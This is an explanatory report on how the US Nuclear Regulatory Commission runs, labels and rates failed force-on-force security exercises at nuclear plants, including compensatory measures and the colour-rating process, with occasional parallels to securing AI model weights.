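# Regulatory consequences of failed force-on-force exercises at nuclear plants, and what they suggest for AI developers

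## What a force-on-force exercise is and what counts as failing one

A force-on-force exercise is a simulated armed attack on a nuclear site. A trained team called the mock adversary force plays the attackers, and the site's guards defend it. Both sides use laser gear and blanks. The US Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC), which licenses and inspects civilian nuclear plants, has routinely included these exercises in its inspections since 2004. The exercises test whether the guards can keep attackers away from the equipment that stops the reactor's fuel from melting.

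Guards sometimes lose these exercises, and the regulator then has to decide how serious the failure is, what the plant must do that day, whether anyone broke a rule, and when to test again. Any government that tested how well an AI developer guards its model weights (the numbers that make up a trained AI model, which anyone who copies them can use to run it) would face much the same decisions. The NRC has been making these decisions for two decades and has changed its approach to some of them.

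### Who defends what, and against whom

The company that holds the NRC licence to run a plant, the licensee, must also defend it, and does so with a private security force. By law, that force must be able to defeat an attack up to the level of the "design basis threat". The NRC's *Report to Congress on the Security Inspection Program for Commercial Power Reactors*, which covers 2025, defines this threat as a set of adversary characteristics, equipment, methods of attack and tactics. At a power reactor, the assumed attackers are saboteurs who want to damage the fuel and release radiation. Two fuel plants that handle highly enriched uranium, one in Virginia and one in Tennessee, must also guard against theft, which is the closer parallel to stolen model weights.

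The licensee's protective strategy is its plan for stopping such an attack. A sensor has to detect the intruders, someone in an alarm station has to see on camera what set it off and report it, and armed responders have to reach protected positions in time, with the right weapons and training, to stop the attackers before they achieve their goal. The NRC's *Basis Document for Security Cornerstone of the Reactor Oversight Process* (2026) treats the guards' response as dependent on every one of these steps, so a plant with excellent marksmen can still fail to stop an attack if a camera is faulty.

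The attackers try to destroy a complete target set. A target set is the smallest combination of equipment or operator actions whose loss would probably cause serious core damage, or a loss of water that exposes spent fuel, unless the plant's operators took extraordinary action.

Suppose a plant has two pumps, A and B, that can each keep cooling water moving through the core, and nothing else at the plant can. If both stop, the fuel overheats and melts, so the target set is the two pumps together. Pump A alone is not a target set, because B can still cool the core. The combination of A, B and the front gate is not one either, because the attackers do not need to disable the gate. Real target sets can also include operator actions. If an operator could still save the core by opening a valve by hand, the attackers would have to prevent that too, and the set would have three members.

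The NRC warns that a protective strategy might not work against the design basis threat if the licensee's target sets are incomplete or inaccurate. For example, guards could successfully defend both pumps while the attackers reached a third piece of equipment that nobody had listed.

### The legal basis

The NRC ran mock attacks on nuclear plants before 2001, suspended them after the September 11 attacks while it reviewed its security programmes, and resumed them in a redesigned form in November 2004. Congress made them compulsory in 2005. Section 170D of the Atomic Energy Act requires the NRC to evaluate security at least once every three years at the classes of facility it considers appropriate. The evaluations must include force-on-force exercises that simulate the design basis threat "to the maximum extent practicable". The NRC must also mitigate any conflict of interest that could influence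 the results, but it can judge what mitigation is necessary and appropriate.

In a neighbouring section, Congress listed what the NRC had to consider when it revised the design basis threat. The list includes attacks by several coordinated teams, help from several plant employees, suicide attackers, approaches by water and air, and explosive devices "of considerable size". The NRC only had to consider these things, so an outsider cannot tell from the list what a plant must be able to defeat.

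For a plant that loses, the important provision of Section 170D is that the Commission "shall ensure" that the licensee corrects material defects in performance that weaken its guards' ability to defeat the design basis threat. The Commission must also report the evaluation results and any corrective action to two committees of Congress every year, in classified and unclassified versions. The section sets no grades, fines or deadline for repairs. Congress left the NRC to decide what other consequences a failure should have, which gave the agency considerable room to make them heavier or lighter without new legislation.

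### How an inspection runs

In a background paper sent to the commissioners in February 2026, the NRC staff describe an inspection as two nonconsecutive weeks on site. During the first, called planning week, inspectors tour the plant, study the written protective strategy, and count the defenders and their positions. They also hold tabletop drills with the licensee, using a mock-up of the site to talk through a series of attacks, including the role of local police and federal agencies. The inspectors then develop a scenario, a particular attack on a particular target set, to test whatever looked weak. Active-duty members of the US Special Operations Command give them technical advice on it.

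During the next two weeks (three weeks starting in 2027), the mock adversary force turns the scenario into a detailed mission and rehearses it. Meanwhile, the licensee prepares the simulations and the instructions for the controllers, the people who run and referee the exercise.

The mock attack then takes place during exercise week. The attackers try to reach and "destroy" enough safety equipment to damage the core or the spent fuel, and the guards try to stop them. The licensee fields two security forces that day because guards carrying blank-firing rifles would be poorly equipped to stop a real attack. One force takes part in the exercise while the other, the normal guard force, continues to protect the plant.

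After the exercise, the licensee holds its own critique, and the inspectors evaluate both the exercise and the critique. They check that the licensee has identified the deficiencies and entered them in its problem identification and resolution programme, the plant's internal system for logging and fixing faults. Finally, the inspectors judge how well the licensee carried out its protective strategy.

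Force-on-force exercises give little idea of how alert the guards are on an ordinary night, because the guards know an attack is coming. Power Magazine reported that the NRC notifies licensees in advance for operational and personnel safety. The number of exercises is also small and has fallen. Each inspection included three until 2014, then two, and since January 2026 only one, alongside an NRC inspection of an exercise that the licensee runs. A further revision, in force since July 2026, gives licensees a larger part in writing the scenarios. After the current three-year cycle ends in 2028, the NRC plans to stop conducting exercises and instead observe a single one that the licensee conducts.

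### The outcome labels

The NRC's response depends on these labels. Their current definitions come from the agency's *Force-on-Force Significance Determination Process* (2025), a procedure that took effect on January 1, 2026. The NRC withheld earlier versions from the public.

An exercise is effective if the protective strategy protected the selected target set from simulated destruction and compromise, and so prevented serious core damage and sabotage of the spent fuel. It is ineffective if the attackers, in simulation, destroyed or compromised every component of the target set. It is indeterminate if an anomaly skewed the results so badly that the inspectors cannot reliably determine the outcome. The NRC gives two examples. One is a serious breakdown in the running of the exercise, including mistakes by controllers. The other is guards beating the attackers with methods not anticipated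 in the protective strategy or the guards' training.

The NRC formerly rated an exercise "marginal" if the licensee prevented the loss of a complete target set, but the attackers simulated the loss of part of it before the guards could neutralise them. The NRC added criteria for marginal performance to its procedure in 2012 and still applied the label to one exercise in 2025. The 2026 procedure omits it.

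At the plant with two pumps, the labels fall as follows.

| What happens in the exercise | Label through 2025 | Label under the 2026 procedure |
|---|---|---|
| The guards stop the attackers before they reach either pump | Effective | Effective |
| The attackers "destroy" pump A, and the guards stop them before pump B | Marginal | Effective, on the most natural reading |
| The attackers "destroy" both pumps | Ineffective | Ineffective |
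| A controller wrongly rules half the attackers dead at the fence, and nobody can tell how the fight would have gone | Indeterminate | Indeterminate |

The second row requires some interpretation because the 2026 procedure does not mention this case. The procedure reserves "ineffective" for the loss of every component, and pump B survived, so the exercise as a whole counts as a success. Inspectors can still examine the loss of pump A, because the procedure also provides for effective exercises that expose deficiencies, and inspectors rate those deficiencies separately under the NRC's ordinary security rules.

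Casualties do not enter into the definitions. Guards who "kill" nine attackers out of ten still lose if the tenth gets to both pumps. If a guard leaves his post on a hunch, runs into the attackers behind a warehouse and stops them all, inspectors may still rate the exercise indeterminate. They want to know whether the protective strategy works, and one guard's luck is very little evidence either way.

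In its report to Congress for 2025, the NRC defined an ineffective exercise more loosely, as one in which the licensee failed to show that it could carry out its protective strategy effectively and in line with its approved plans and the NRC's requirements. The newer wording is narrower and easier to apply because it depends on a fact about the target set, and two inspectors who watched the same exercise should agree on that fact.

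### What a lost exercise proves

Losing an exercise is evidence of a weakness in the defence, but it does not necessarily mean the licensee broke a rule, and the NRC distinguishes between the two. Regulatory action usually starts from a performance deficiency, which is a licensee's failure to meet a requirement or one of its own standards when it could reasonably have foreseen and prevented the failure.

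The defenders could lose both pumps for quite different reasons. The licensee might have posted fewer armed responders than its security plan promised. That breaks a requirement, and the licensee could easily have foreseen it. Or every guard might have followed the approved plan exactly, and the attackers found a route that neither the licensee nor the NRC had thought of. A real attacker could use the same route, so the danger is no smaller, but it is much harder to name a failure that someone should have prevented. Finally, the exercise might have misrepresented a sound defence. King (2026), writing as the NRC's executive director for operations, pointed out in *Recommendations for Revising the Security Baseline Inspection Program* that artificial features such as simulations and time-outs can skew performance.

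Under the NRC's general manual for rating findings, the agency does not rate a significant weakness that has no performance deficiency behind it, such as an unforeseen attack route. It leaves the weakness to other processes, including rulemaking. As King described the practice for force-on-force exercises, however, the NRC treated an ineffective exercise as a failure of the protective strategy, and that failure as a performance deficiency. This has some logic, because the rules require a site to be able to defend itself against the design basis threat, and a site that has just lost to a simulation of that threat appears to have shown that it cannot.

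One exercise may not be enough to support that conclusion, though. King noted that a single exercise may end quickly or test only a narrow line of attack, and asked for two per inspection. The commissioners kept it at one, as recorded in *Staff Requirements* (Safford, 2026). A plant may lose partly through bad luck, and a win on its north side is little evidence that it could defend the south. Still, NRC staff wrote in 2026 that the exercises continue to reveal weaknesses that are not readily visible in security plans, even at sites that have been through several earlier rounds. A loss is a good reason to look for the cause, which determines whether anyone is at fault.

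### What follows a loss

When a plant loses an exercise, the licensee sets up compensatory measures where the weakness calls for them. These are temporary protections, such as an extra guard post, that stay in place while it works on a lasting repair. Until now, the NRC has recorded the loss as a finding, its term for a performance deficiency it judges more than minor, and rated it on a colour scale from Green to Red. The rating helps determine what further action the agency takes, and the agency has the power to order a plant to shut down. After the licensee corrects the cause, the NRC returns for a "re-visit action". If the exercise was ineffective, the NRC reviews the corrections and conducts a new exercise itself. If it was indeterminate, a lighter follow-up may be enough. In April 2026 the Commission approved dropping these outcome labels, although the NRC's *Table of Contents* (2026)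 for its inspection manual still listed the procedure that defines them at the end of August.

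## Compensatory measures in the first hours and days

When a plant fails an exercise, its reactor is usually still running, and the guards on regular duty, who took no part in the mock attack, are still using the protective strategy that just failed. If the mock attackers won because of a flaw in that strategy, a real attacker could exploit it the same night. The licensee therefore has to cover the weakness before it has worked out a lasting repair, and sometimes before it is sure what the weakness is.

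This duty comes from the NRC's regulations and does not depend on how inspectors label the exercise, so it should still apply after the Commission's decision to drop the outcome labels.

### Finding the cause

The first step is a documented critique, which Appendix B to Part 73 of the NRC's regulations (reproduced by FindLaw) requires after every force-on-force exercise, including those that licensees run themselves. The participants identify failures in "performance, plans, equipment or strategies". If a failure weakens the protective strategy, the licensee must enter it in the plant's fault-logging system, the corrective action programme, "to ensure that timely corrections are made". Appendix B does not specify a number of days for this. The licensee must also protect the details of the failures, which would be useful to an attacker.

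The licensee then has to decide how much of the loss was real. Suppose the attackers reached pumps A and B through a north door that one guard was supposed to cover. If he shot them in time but his laser gear failed to register the hits, the plant may need no extra protection. If a camera was broken and nobody warned him, the plant needs someone to watch the door until a technician fixes the camera. If everything worked and he stood where the plan put him, but he could not see the door from there, the plant needs a second post or a different position for him.

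Appendix B requires licensees to minimise the artificial features of an exercise, but they cannot remove them all. A cautious licensee can post a guard at the door while it compares the controllers' notes with the laser records, since both pumps could be exposed without one. If the laser gear turns out to have caused the failure, the licensee can withdraw the guard, having paid some unnecessary wages.

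### Broken equipment and failed plans

The main rule on temporary protection is section 73.55 of Title 10, the Code of Federal Regulations' *Requirements for physical protection of licensed activities in nuclear power reactors*. As it stood in July 2026, paragraph (b) requires the licensee to ensure that its capabilities to "detect, assess, interdict, and neutralize" attackers, up to the design basis threat, are "maintained at all times". Paragraph (o) deals with compensatory measures and has three parts:

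- The licensee must work out what it will do, and by what criteria, when security equipment breaks down or works poorly.
- The measures must provide protection equivalent to what the equipment provided before it failed.
- The licensee must put them in place within "specific time frames necessary to meet the requirements" of paragraph (b), and its security plans must describe those time frames.

A compensatory measure works well for the broken camera. The camera let someone in an alarm station see who was at the north door. A guard with a radio who watches the door continuously can do roughly the same job, and an inspector can compare the guard's coverage with the camera's.

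Paragraph (o) fits the case of the badly placed guard much less well. Nothing has broken, and the earlier level of protection is the one that just failed the exercise, so restoring it would not be enough. The licensee must instead find a measure that would stop the design basis threat, as paragraph (b) requires, and that standard is harder to meet and much harder to check. Paragraph (b) also requires the licensee to use the corrective action programme to correct failures in its physical protection programme and prevent them from recurring.

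The NRC's *Clarification of Compensatory Measure Requirements for Physical Protection Program Deficiencies* (2017) announced a regulatory issue summary, a notice to licensees about how the agency interprets its existing requirements. The summary's full title, as listed in the NRC's *Regulatory Issue Summaries*, covers "Protective Strategy Deficiencies" as well as degraded or inoperable equipment. The NRC evidently expects compensatory measures for both, and regards a faulty strategy as distinct from faulty equipment.

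### Who chooses the measure and who checks it

When a weakness appears, the licensee makes the first decision by choosing a compensatory measure. It writes the criteria and time frames for these measures into security plans that the Commission approves. The NRC does not have to approve the detailed procedures in advance, but it can inspect them. An NRC representative can also ask the licensee to demonstrate that its guards can carry out their duties.

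The inspectors' role is less clear. Tabirian (2016), in *NRC’s 2015 Security Inspections Yield Mostly Low-Significance Findings*, reported the NRC as saying that when its inspectors identify a security finding, they ensure that the licensee puts compensatory measures in place. In its report to Congress for 2025, the NRC wrote that significant deficiencies from exercises receive a prompt review and that compensatory measures follow "when appropriate", but it did not specify who decides that or whether the inspectors stay on site until the measures are in place. The inspection procedure that might settle both points is not public. Under the published rules, the licensee first judges whether a measure is sufficient, and the NRC can disagree.

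It is difficult to judge whether a compensatory measure corrects a strategy that failed. Inspectors can easily confirm that an added guard is at the north door with a rifle and a radio. Finding out whether he would have changed the result means repeating the mock attack, but the licensee needs an answer long before anyone can organise another full exercise. Tabletop drills and computer simulations are quicker, but they rely on assumptions about how the guards will perform, which the failed exercise may have just cast doubt on.

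Reporting duties provide a further check. The Code of Federal Regulations (2024) has separate sections on notifying the NRC of physical security events, on written follow-up reports and on records, but none of their headings mentions exercises. The NRC's *Modernizing Security Requirements* (2026), a proposed rule published in June, includes a revised notification duty that links reporting to compensatory measures. A licensee would have eight hours to notify the NRC of a failure or vulnerability in a security system that could let an intruder or contraband into a protected part of the site, if it had not put compensatory measures in place within the required time.

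A licensee that covered the north door on time would have nothing to report under this provision. If it missed its deadline, it would probably have to call, although a lawyer could argue about whether a badly placed guard is a vulnerability in a "security or safeguards system". The NRC would learn little from the call after an exercise it ran itself, since its inspectors would have watched the loss. The call would matter more after an exercise the licensee ran with no inspector present.

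### What the measures cost

Tabirian, drawing on the NRC's 2016 letter to the Senate, gives more armed personnel and additional physical or cyber security measures as examples of compensatory measures. At the north door, the licensee might add an armed post, move an existing guard to a position with a view of the door, or place a barrier that slows the attackers until other guards arrive. Moving a guard costs little, but it may leave whatever he was watching before unwatched. A barrier needs few extra staff once in place, but it could also obstruct operators who have to reach the pumps in an emergency.

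Adding a guard post is the simplest of these measures, but it takes many guard hours if it stays in place for weeks. One post staffed around the clock uses 168 guard hours a week, which is the work of more than four full-time guards, before allowing for leave or training. Two such posts would use 2,016 hours over six weeks.

Yadav (2026), a scientist at Idaho National Laboratory, writes in *Methodology for Risk Informed Assessment of Physical Security Compensatory Measures* that the traditional response to broken security equipment is to post guards immediately. He puts the burden of degraded or inoperable equipment, such as fences, cameras and sensors, at more than 2,000 hours a year at a single facility, but does not specify whether these are hours of guards' time or hours when equipment was out of service. If they are guard hours, they equal roughly one full-time job. By his account, security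 staff already make up nearly 20% of the workforce at several plants.

In 2014 the Commission ordered a lessons-learned review of the force-on-force programme. The review found that "in certain cases" licensees were taking immediate compensatory measures that the NRC's regulations and guidance did not require, and the agency responded with the 2017 summary. The finding is consistent with paragraph (o), which requires action within suitable time frames but does not require every measure to be immediate. For instance, if a second camera covers the north door, the plant may be able to detect an intruder there just as well when the first camera is broken.

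The phrase "in certain cases" doesn't show how common the practice was or what it cost. Licensees may also have had a sensible reason for it, since posting a guard at once avoids an argument with an inspector over whether the plant could have waited.

Yadav proposes calculating how soon a plant should take compensatory measures. His method uses simulated attacks to estimate the chance that the plant's defence succeeds, first with all equipment working and then with some of it impaired. The plant would act immediately, within 36 hours or within 72 hours, depending on how high the chance remains and how far it has fallen. He tried the method on an imaginary plant with 12 perimeter sectors, using seven attack scenarios.

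The scenarios do not count equally. If P is the chance that the guards win a scenario with all equipment working, the scenario's weight before scaling is 1/P − 1. A scenario they win 95% of the time has a weight of about 0.05, and one they win 80% of the time has a weight of 0.25. Damage that affects the second scenario therefore counts nearly five times as much, which makes sense because the plant has less margin there.

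The method would give licensees a better reason for waiting than an informal judgement, but it is still a proposal, and a trial with data from a real plant is listed as future work. It is also designed for broken equipment and starts from a trusted estimate of how well the intact defence performs, which a lost exercise gives the licensee reason to doubt.

### Withdrawing the measure

Compensatory measures for failed equipment have a clear end point, because Section 73.55 requires the licensee to test security equipment after a repair and before returning it to service. Once the camera at the north door passes its test, the guard posted in its place can leave.

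Paragraph (o) has no equivalent test for a failed strategy. The licensee might change the plan, build a permanent position that overlooks the door, train the guards to use it and then withdraw the temporary post. The corrective action process and the NRC's follow-up inspection address whether the new arrangement would stop an attack.

Paragraph (o) also sets no limit on how long compensatory measures can last. A licensee could post an extra guard at a door for months as long as the protection remained equivalent. Its only reasons to fix the problem sooner would be the guard's wages and the general duty to make timely corrections. The NRC's 2026 proposal would forbid using compensatory measures "in lieu of performing timely repair" at sites that hold moderately sensitive nuclear material, but it does not include the same sentence for power reactors.

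### What the June 2026 proposal would change

The proposal would leave paragraph (o) essentially as it is, but several neighbouring provisions would change.

| Subject | Rule as of July 2026 | NRC's proposal |
|---|---|---|
| Compensatory measures for degraded equipment, 73.55(o) | Equivalent protection within set time frames | No change in substance |
| Separate duty in 73.55(n) to compensate for failed equipment | Included | Removed |
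| General standard of protection | "High assurance" | "Reasonable assurance" |
| Weaknesses that exercises expose | Licensee enters them in the corrective action programme | Licensee must address them so that corrections are timely |
| Minimum number of armed responders | Ten | Licensee determines the number |
| Written report after an eight-hour notification | Required | No longer required |

Some of these changes are smaller than they look. The Commission decided in 2016 that high assurance and reasonable assurance are functionally equivalent. Paragraph (o) would still cover failed equipment if the duty in 73.55(n) were removed. The NRC also still expects licensees to correct weaknesses through their corrective action programmes, even though Appendix B would no longer require them to record each one in those programmes.

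Removing the minimum of ten responders could matter more, because a plant that employs fewer guards has fewer people to send to an extra post after losing an exercise.

The comment period closed on July 27. The NRC had apparently not adopted the proposal by October 28, when *Rule to Streamline Licensing for Reactor Designs OK'd* (gHale, 2026) described a different rule as the first major change to reactor regulations the agency had finalised under the same executive order.

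### Why the reactor normally keeps running

Paragraph (o) does not tie the reactor's operation to weaknesses in security. The NRC can order a shutdown, but a plant that loses an exercise normally strengthens its guard force and keeps generating electricity. There are two good reasons for this, and both have limits.

One reason to use extra guards as a compensatory measure is that a licensee can add them quickly. During exercise week it already has two security forces, so it may have more trained people to call on than at any other time. This reason is strong if the exercise exposed a specific gap, such as an unwatched door.

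Extra guards help less if the problem lies in the layout of the site or in the whole plan. They achieve little if attackers can take a route outside everyone's line of fire, or if a protected position would take weeks to build. New hires also can't start immediately. Section 73.55 bars anyone from security duties without the necessary training, equipment and qualifications, and guards who respond to attacks currently need at least 40 hours of on-the-job training before they start. The licensee therefore has to ask its existing guards to work longer hours, and fatigue also weakens security.

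The other reason is that a stopped core still needs cooling. Shutting down a reactor ends the chain reaction, but radioactive material in the fuel continues to give off heat. This decay heat is roughly 6.5% of the reactor's previous power at the moment of shutdown, 1.5% after an hour, 0.4% after a day and 0.2% after a week. For a reactor that produces 3,000 megawatts of heat, that is about 195 megawatts at first and about 12 a day later. If attackers destroy pumps A and B that evening, the fuel can still overheat and melt. Spent fuel in the storage pool also needs water whether or not the reactor is running.

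A shutdown therefore does not remove the target, just as switching off an AI model does not stop a thief from copying its weights. The NRC says sites with all their fuel in dry storage have lower risk because they have no fuelled reactor and their spent fuel is in robust casks. Such sites also have no reactor target sets to defend. A plant cannot move all its fuel to dry storage in the days after a failed exercise, because fuel needs years in the pool before it can go into a cask.

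A week after shutdown, however, the core gives off about a thirtieth of the heat that it did at the moment of shutdown. The water around the fuel would take much longer to boil away, so operators would have more time to open a valve by hand or connect a portable pump. Some combinations of equipment might then no longer be target sets, because operators would have enough time to prevent damage after losing them.

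Decay heat is therefore a good reason not to rely on a shutdown for protection on the first night, but a much weaker reason to reject a shutdown that lasts for weeks. The case for stopping the reactor is strongest when extra guards cannot make up for the weakness and the permanent repair will be slow.

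## How the regulator rates the seriousness of a failure

After the licensee has compensated for a weakness, the NRC decides how serious the failure was using the significance determination process, a set of procedures that rates findings on a colour scale from Green (least serious) to Red (most serious). Under the procedure that took effect on January 1, 2026, a lost exercise can be rated only Green. An inspector who found the same weakness on an ordinary visit could give it a more serious rating of White or even Yellow.

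### What the colours measure

The parent procedure, the NRC's *Significance Determination Process* (2026), bases each colour on how much the licensee's failure increased the estimated frequency of core damage.

| Colour | Significance | Added core-damage accidents per year of operation |
|---|---|---|
| Green | Very low | Up to 1 in 1,000,000 |
| White | Low | 1 in 1,000,000 to 1 in 100,000 |
| Yellow | Moderate | 1 in 100,000 to 1 in 10,000 |
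| Red | High | More than 1 in 10,000 |

A Green rating means the licensee's performance is acceptable and the NRC's objectives are "fully met". White and Yellow still count as acceptable performance, but with a smaller safety margin. Only Red implies that the loss of margin may be unacceptable.

Engineers can estimate these frequencies for a faulty pump because they know roughly how often such pumps fail and how often a plant needs one. But for attacks, NRC staff told the commissioners in *Recommended Revisions to the Baseline Security Significance Determination Process* (2025) that they had no realistic way to estimate how often attackers would strike or guards would fail. Assuming that an attack was certain would greatly overstate the risk. Security inspectors therefore choose a colour by comparing the failure with written descriptions, so a White for security is not based on a calculated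 risk, whereas a White for a pump can be.

The parent procedure also distinguishes a fault from the conduct that caused it. If a pump fails because the licensee did not write a proper maintenance procedure, the broken pump is a degraded condition and the failure to write the procedure is the deficient performance. Inspectors rate the added risk that the deficient performance produced. A lost exercise is hard to fit into this scheme because it is a test result, which does not by itself show what conduct was at fault.

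### The rule for a lost exercise

The force-on-force procedure is short enough to set out as a series of steps:

1. Inspectors decide whether a problem with the exercise is a performance deficiency and whether it is more than minor. If it fails either test, there is no finding and no colour.
2. If the deficiency is unrelated to how the licensee performed in the exercise, inspectors rate it under the general security process. The NRC puts errors in target sets in this group.
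3. If the exercise was effective but exposed deficiencies, inspectors also use the general process.
4. If the exercise was indeterminate, they use the general process for any deficiencies and choose a re-visit action.
5. If the exercise was ineffective, the finding is Green, and a re-visit action follows.

The fifth step does not take into account how badly the guards lost. The finding is Green whether the attackers reach pumps A and B within minutes without meeting a guard, or reach pump B after a long fight with one attacker left. The finding is also the same whether the weakness they used was a week old or ten years old.

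A plant that fails the repeat exercise goes through the same steps and gets another Green. The NRC lists questions that inspectors may consider before rating a repeat failure, such as whether the licensee's own corrections contributed to it. However, the procedure provides no colour above Green for an ineffective exercise, whatever the answers are.

The only exception is a clause that gives NRC managers discretion to look further at flaws in a protective strategy that the procedure does not capture properly. In an earlier draft, the NRC also said that managers could then "determine the appropriate level of regulatory oversight". The final version omits those words, so it is unclear what managers could do after a second look.

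### Where the automatic Green came from

The date when a loss could no longer be rated above Green is uncertain because the NRC withheld the first three versions of the force-on-force procedure and has published only a line or so about each.

| Version | What the public record shows |
|---|---|
| July 2005 | First issue |
| July 2012 | Better tools for screening failed exercises, and criteria for marginal performance |
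| January 2014 | Full revision to reflect changes in the exercise programme |
| Draft for the 2019 reform proposal | An ineffective exercise rates Green |
| September 2025, in force January 2026 | An ineffective exercise rates Green |

The 2019 draft is the earliest public text to include the automatic Green rating. The Commission approved the wider reform in May 2024, and the rule took effect at the start of 2026.

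In practice, though, the NRC was already rating every loss Green between 2018 and 2025. Guards lost eight exercises in that period, never more than two in a year, and the 2014 version was in force throughout. Either that version already capped the rating at Green, or inspectors could have rated the losses higher and chose not to each time.

King told the commissioners that the most significant changes to the programme since 2004 had been to the number of exercises and the treatment of violations associated with their outcomes. He did not say when the treatment of violations changed or whether losses had once been rated as more serious.

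The reason for the cap is also partly a guess. The NRC attributed the 2025 rewrite to the Commission's decision to cut the exercises in each inspection from two to one, and gave no separate reason for the Green rule. The 2019 draft's list of figures includes a "Tabulation Table for 2 FOF Exercises" (FOF stands for force-on-force), but the table itself covers only one exercise. The title is probably left over from the 2014 version. If so, that version combined the results of two exercises into one rating, and it may have treated two losses more severely than one. With only one exercise per inspection, there would have been no second result to combine.

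The NRC has struggled to rate security failures since it began grading them by colour. It issued its first procedure for physical protection in April 2000 and replaced it within a year. The revision history of *Security Significance Determination Process for Power Reactors* (2026) describes the original procedure as "incompatible with assessing the significance of inspection findings".

### The general security process

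The NRC rates most other physical security deficiencies using its *Baseline Security Significance Determination Process for Power Reactors* (2026), a rewritten version of which took effect on July 9. The staff wanted a new version largely because inspectors using the old one could assign different colours to the same facts.

Two cases from 2022 had made this problem urgent. In one, a member of the public walked into a plant's protected area through an unlocked door, and the guards detected the intruder immediately. Some NRC staff thought the guidance led to a White finding, and others thought Green. In the other, a vehicle bomb could have bypassed a barrier that relied on natural terrain, and the NRC first rated the problem White. Both cases ended as Green, after the staff had spent far more effort on them than they thought a Green finding deserved.

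The new process asks how much the deficiency could harm the plant's defence, and how likely an attacker would be to find and use it. Inspectors rate the harm, or impact, as low, medium or high. These are the descriptions closest to what an exercise tests:

| Impact | Weakness in the protective strategy | Guards unable to respond |
|---|---|---|
| Low | Attackers could compromise part of a target set | One |
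| Medium | Attackers could compromise a complete target set, but the strategy can respond | Several, but not a full shift |
| High | Attackers could compromise a complete target set, and the strategy cannot prevent it | A full shift |

If a deficiency fits the descriptions of several levels, inspectors use the highest. A deficiency below the low level is minor and receives no colour.

Inspectors then rate the likelihood of exploitation from I to III. For a flaw built into the licensee's plans, training or procedures, these criteria matter most:

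| Criterion | Level I | Level II | Level III |
|---|---|---|---|
| How long the flaw lasted | Less than 30 days | 30 days to one year | More than one year |
| Who could notice it | It was not readily observable or predictable | People with access to the site or to ordinary procedures | Anyone, from public information or observation |
| How much of the perimeter's detection system it affected | A limited or isolated part | Several consecutive sections | More than 75%, or a component whose failure alone defeats the system |

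Inspectors rate a one-off human mistake by who was involved rather than how long it lasted. They treat a mistake involving a visitor as more serious than one involving only vetted staff, because a visitor is more likely to be an attacker.

When several criteria apply, inspectors average their levels and round to the nearest whole number, rounding halves up. For example, levels I and II average 1.5, which becomes II. The NRC's *Technical Basis for the Baseline Security Significance Determination Process* (2026) justifies averaging on the ground that a factor that makes a weakness harder to exploit may offset one that makes it easier.

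The colour is then the cell where the two ratings meet:

| Impact | Likelihood I | Likelihood II | Likelihood III |
|---|---|---|---|
| Low | Green | Green | Green |
| Medium | Green | Green | White |
| High | Green | White | Yellow |

Inspectors may not add deficiencies together to reach a higher colour. Five low-impact problems at one plant are five Green findings. If one deficiency has several examples, inspectors rate it by the worst one. The staff considered giving repeated problems more weight but decided that combining low-risk issues would be inappropriate, although repetition can show that a mistake is really a flaw in the licensee's programme.

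This rule stops inspectors from combining trivial findings into a serious one. The drawback is that attackers can combine weaknesses. A slow camera, a gap in a fence and a guard with a long run to his position might each do little harm alone, but together let a team reach both pumps. An inspector could still describe the combination as a single vulnerability in the protective strategy, but would first have to notice that the three problems could be exploited together.

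Inspectors rate some deficiencies with separate charts instead of the matrix. For an unguarded tunnel or pipe into the protected area, they count the barriers and sensors between the opening and a complete target set. Two or more give a Green rating, one gives White and none gives Yellow. An opening created by unplanned work lasting less than seven days is always Green.

Another chart covers sensitive security documents, and is the NRC's closest equivalent to a rating for badly stored model weights. If a licensee puts a plant's protective strategy on an unapproved computer network, the finding is Green if someone discovers this within seven days and the licensee starts cleaning it up within 24 hours of discovery. Otherwise it is White. Inspectors do not consider whether an outsider obtained the file, since that may be beyond the licensee's control.

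### Rating the blind post

If the planned post for the guard at the north door has no view of the door, attackers who come through it can destroy pumps A and B before anyone stops them. The impact is high because the weakness exposes a complete target set and the strategy cannot prevent the loss.

Suppose the post has been in the plan for more than a year, which is level III. The blind spot is hard to observe, and someone would need the plant's protected security procedures to work it out, which is level I. The average of 3 and 1 is 2, or level II, and high impact at level II gives a White rating.

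The result depends on how long the flaw lasted and who could have noticed it. If the impact is high and only these two criteria apply, the rules produce the following colours:

| How long the flaw lasted | Hard to observe (I) | Visible to people on site (II) | Visible to the public (III) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Less than 30 days (I) | Green | White | White |
| 30 days to one year (II) | White | White | Yellow |
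| More than one year (III) | White | Yellow | Yellow |

Only one of the nine combinations is Green. The rounding rule also strongly affects the rating. If a cleaner with ordinary site access could see that the guard had no view of the door, the levels would be III and II, and their average of 2.5 would round to a Yellow finding.

Inspectors also have some freedom over which criteria to count, though the new tables leave less room for argument than before. In one NRC example, a full shift of guards worked for 60 days without the training they needed. The NRC counted only the duration, which was level II, and the result was White. In another, guards lacked required equipment for 90 days, and the NRC counted both the duration and the fact that the problem was hard to observe. Either approach would have given the same colour in these two cases. For the blind post, however, leaving out the second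 criterion would raise the likelihood from II to III and the colour from White to Yellow.

### White on inspection, Green after a defeat

If the blind post had been discovered because mock attackers destroyed both pumps, the force-on-force procedure would have rated the loss Green. The two procedures may have been in use together only briefly. The technical basis issued in July no longer lists the force-on-force part, and the Commission had already approved an end to findings for lost exercises, as Safford recorded in April. The difference still matters because any regulator that both inspects defences and stages attacks on them has to decide whether to rate the results the same way.

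There is a reasonable case for treating a lost exercise leniently. The artificial features of an exercise sometimes decide its result. The NRC ruled four exercises indeterminate in 2015 and one in 2016, for reasons that included controllers failing to manage the simulation properly. Inspectors also aim the scenario at the plant's apparent weak points, which real attackers might never find.

Even a fair exercise is only a small sample of how well a plant can defend itself. Suppose that one plant in ten has a seriously weak defence, and that weak plants lose 40% of their exercises while sound plants lose 3%. These figures are invented, but they imply an overall loss rate of 6.7%, close to the two losses in 33 exercises in 2025. Out of 1,000 exercises, weak plants would lose 40 and sound plants 27. A plant that has just lost would therefore have about a 60% chance of being weak, up from 10%.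 But two out of five losses would come from sound plants, so a severe rating for every loss would often be unfair.

Artificial conditions are a weaker reason to discount a loss than they seem, however, because the procedure already has a separate label for exercises spoiled by an anomaly. Inspectors who call an exercise ineffective have decided that they can rely on its outcome, so discounting the loss when rating its seriousness counts the same doubt twice.

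There is also little evidence that the attackers are unrealistically strong. According to the NRC's *Options and Recommendations for the Force-on-Force Inspection Program* (2016), a working group compared the attackers' tactics with intelligence on real terrorist groups. It found the tactics consistent with those groups and with the design basis threat, and recommended no changes. Some people outside the agency thought the tactics went too far but gave the NRC no specific examples. The NRC was reviewing its own programme, and much of the evidence is classified, so outsiders have to take the conclusion largely on trust.

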